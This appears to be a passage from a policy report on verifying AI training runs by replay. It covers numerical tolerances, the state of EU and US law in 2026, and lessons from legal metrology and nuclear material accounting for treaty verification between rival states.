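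For such a check, the trainer has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the parallelism layout, the software versions and the batch size. Rounding differences are then useful evidence of which hardware and software produced a result.

This work makes exact replay between rivals more plausible, but the experiments covered only text generation, and nobody has yet used the method to reproduce a training step. Cankaya notes that the software for computing gradients still uses atomic additions in several places, although deterministic alternatives exist. The imitation program also covers only NVIDIA chips.

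### The law in December 2026

Neither EU nor US law sets a tolerance for replayed training. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The Act does not require anyone to replay training, and neither Legal 500's article nor Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists such a requirement among the amendments that took effect in July.

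Technical standards under the Act are unlikely to include such a duty soon. The standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, are late, and lawmakers have postponed the related obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. Those standards also don't govern the training of general-purpose models.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models let developers estimate their training computation with an error of up to 30%. This is the closest thing to a numerical tolerance in the EU's rules. The estimate matters because models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations face extra obligations. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them.

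In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines implement a voluntary accord from September. People outside the process won't know whether the standards cover replay until they are published.

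Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which the publication Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
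- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be well placed to replay segments on a company's own chips.

None of these is law, and none of the provisions that Transformer describes involves replay or a numerical tolerance, so a legally mandated tolerance is only a proposal. An international one may still become relevant, since the Commission was considering a global AI deal in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

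### Three ways to write the rule

A government that wanted to mandate replay could set a numerical tolerance, prescribe a way of measuring one, or require training that anyone with the right equipment can reproduce exactly.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed number | The replayed and reported weights may differ by at most 1% of the segment displacement. |
| Prescribed calibration | The limit is three times the largest difference that an approved laboratory measures in honest replays on the permitted chips. |
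| Reproducible training | Repeating any training step on the declared chip and software must give the same bits. |

A fixed number is the easiest rule to understand and enforce. Everyone knows it in advance, and it needs no calibration, which someone could manipulate and a small company would have to pay for. But no single number suits all training. A 1% limit would reject some honest trainers in the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, where the worst honest errors reached 8.4% of displacement. In the earlier worked example with gradient noise, the same limit would be loose enough to let a trainer secretly replace 1 training example in 200.

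A fixed number also becomes outdated. Cankaya found that moving between two versions of NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5% on the same type of chip. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations shows how hard it is to keep a legal threshold current. Ansari notes that the computation used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, while the Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them.

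If the law prescribes a calibration procedure, the tolerance can be updated for new models and chips. The law could specify the measure, the permitted chips, the number of replays and the safety factor, much as Su and colleagues do in their protocol, and let a laboratory work out the tolerance. The regulator would still have to guard against anyone who gains from distorting the measurements.

This form is hardest on small companies, because a shorter training run needs just as much calibration. Calibrating on ten GPU models in the earlier example took 11% as much computation as a million-step run, but it would take 110% as much as a run with 100,000 steps. A regulator could reduce the calibration each company has to do by publishing limits for common combinations of model, chip and software.

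With a published list, a company couldn't use a new chip until someone had calibrated it. The most popular manufacturer's chips would probably be calibrated first, which would give that manufacturer an advantage. The law could reduce this advantage by giving every manufacturer the right to have its chips calibrated within a set time.

If a regulator or treaty required developers to train reproducibly, there would be no need to argue over how much difference to allow. Bit-exact training on one kind of chip can be only a few percent slower, but getting exact results across different kinds of chip made OPEN-1B's training about nine times slower. A government could reasonably require large developers to make training reproducible on one kind of chip, but could hardly require it across different kinds.

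If the duty covers only the declared chip, the verifier needs access to every kind of chip that trainers use. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each. A regulator with a limited budget might buy only NVIDIA chips and push developers toward them. The duty would also be easier for some companies to meet than others. Baker and colleagues report that Google trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure using its own chips, while developers that use GPUs may have to replace some of their fastest software. For a small company, that software work could cost more than the slowdown.

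Any of these rules could exempt small training runs. The EU offers simplified documentation and lower fines to companies with fewer than 750 employees, if they also meet limits on turnover or assets. For replay, it would be better to base the exemption on the amount of computation used than on company size, because a company with 50 employees can rent enough chips to train a very large model.

For now, prescribed calibration is the most practical choice for domestic law, as long as the law also caps the resulting tolerance. Exact replay on the declared chip is more attractive for a treaty between rivals, who are less likely to agree on what counts as harmless noise.

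### Permitted errors in scales and meters

Legal metrology, the regulation of measurements used in trade, has long experience with mandated tolerances. Recommendation R 76 of the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sets the permitted errors for shop scales. For an ordinary scale with steps of 5 grams, they are:

| Load | Permitted error at first inspection | Permitted error in use |
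|---|---|---|
| up to 2.5 kg | 2.5 g | 5 g |
| 2.5 to 10 kg | 5 g | 10 g |
| above 10 kg | 7.5 g | 15 g |

The law sets these numbers according to the load and the scale's step size, so the same rule works for a kitchen scale and a truck scale. A replay tolerance could likewise be a fixed share of segment displacement, with different shares for different number formats. R 76 also requires the test weights' error to be at most a third of the error permitted for the scale. For replay, this would mean using a verifier whose noise is at most a third of the tolerance.

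The EU's rules for gas meters address small errors that always favor the same side. At normal flow rates, a meter of class 1.5 may be wrong by up to 1.5%, but if all its errors have the same sign, none may exceed 1%. The manufacturer also may not exploit the permitted error to favor either party. A limit on the running total of differences would address such one-sided errors in replay.

Metrology is more useful for deciding how to structure a tolerance rule than for deciding how large the tolerance should be. An inspector can test a scale with a known mass, but nobody knows the exactly correct weights of a trained model. The noise in training also varies with the model, data and phase of training, while a scale behaves much the same in every shop.

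### Measurement error in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors face a problem closer to replay, because they have to distinguish measurement error from deliberate cheating by a state. At a plant that processes plutonium, they compare the material that should be there with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = starting inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

The result is almost never exactly zero, even if nobody has taken any material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists the measurement uncertainty that inspectors should expect, as a share of the material handled. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from spent fuel. These figures are standard deviations, so results will often be further from zero than this even when nothing has been taken. The agency commonly sets its alarm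 threshold so that the chance of a false alarm is no more than 5% for each balance.

Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. The standard deviation is then 80 kilograms, and an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate goes off at about 132 kilograms. A theft has to be about 263 kilograms to have a 95% chance of being detected. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one nuclear weapon, so the smallest theft that accounting alone would reliably detect is enough for more than 30 weapons.

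More frequent accounting helps, just as shorter segments can help a verifier. If the plant does its accounting every month and the error stays at 1% of the material handled, the reliably detectable amount falls to about 22 kilograms. A thief could still take a little each month, so inspectors also have to check the total over many periods.

The agency supplements accounting with cameras and seals to detect material leaving by routes that the measurements would miss. A treaty on AI would need similar support for replay, such as the chip logs, network taps and whistleblower programs that Baker and colleagues describe, because the smallest change that replay can detect might be much larger than the smallest change that matters.

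Nuclear accounting also supports prescribing a calibration method rather than a fixed threshold. All plants calculate their alarm levels by the same method, but the result depends on the plant and its measurements. The IAEA publishes target values for the accuracy of each measurement technique, so a state can't excuse a large discrepancy by using poor instruments. A treaty could set similar targets for replay noise on each chip and number format.

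### When one state accuses another

Even a low rate of false alarms would eventually lead to a false accusation. If a treaty covered 20 large training runs a year and audits failed 1% of honest runs, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 87%.

Baker and colleagues say that one possible response in extreme cases is a precautionary pause, in which the accused turns off some or all of its AI clusters. At $2 per chip-hour, the price they use for an H100, shutting down 100,000 chips for 30 days would waste $144 million in computing time. The political damage could be worse, because the accused state might refuse further inspections and the accuser might abandon its own restraint in the belief that its rival already has.

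An investigation can also expose the trainer's secrets. If a failed replay gives the verifier the right to read the trainer's code, the verifier has a reason to want failures and to argue for a tight tolerance. The agreement should therefore not treat a failed replay as a finding of guilt, and it should state in advance how much information each further check may reveal.

Resolving ambiguity in nuclear inspections can be expensive. In 1994, the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, drew attention to about 70 kilograms of plutonium that inspectors couldn't measure accurately at a Japanese fuel plant because it was stuck in the equipment. According to the institute, the operator spent about $100 million replacing equipment and recovering material, which reduced the amount to less than 10 kilograms. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings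 by taking a plant's physical inventory again, which is slow and expensive but can settle the question.

The equivalent for training is to replay the disputed segment under stricter conditions. If the trainer used deterministic software, a replay on the same chip model and software version should match bit for bit. A mismatch would be strong evidence of a false record or a hardware fault, and replaying a neighboring segment could help distinguish the two.

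A match on the trainer's chips wouldn't always clear the trainer, because a chip with a hidden function could reproduce the falsified result. If the segment matches on those chips but diverges far beyond the tolerance on every other kind of chip, the verifier has reason to suspect the trainer's chips. The verifier could then settle the question by emulating the chip's documented arithmetic on a trusted CPU, without relying on either side's AI hardware.

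This might be practical for a single segment. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and a segment of 100 steps with a million tokens each, training needs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or six per weight and token. With Cankaya's figures for CPU speed and a tenfold slowdown for the imitation, 100 CPUs would need about four days. Cankaya expects the slowdown to be at least tenfold, and an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using one. The states should therefore test the method on a training step before they depend on it.

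If the trainer's software wasn't deterministic, the verifier can instead replay the training repeatedly on the declared chip. The trusted cluster could also release the 46 gradient percentiles from Su and colleagues' protocol, which take up less than 200 bytes. The accused state's experts could use them to see how large and widespread the difference is, while learning almost nothing about the model.

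Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission of experts from both sides to handle ambiguous findings, as in past arms control agreements. The commission could keep the first failure confidential and call it unresolved until the stricter check is complete. That check requires trainers to keep the disputed checkpoints, the software and a record of the hardware. The treaty should make failure to keep them a separate violation, so that a state can't avoid the stricter check by losing the evidence.
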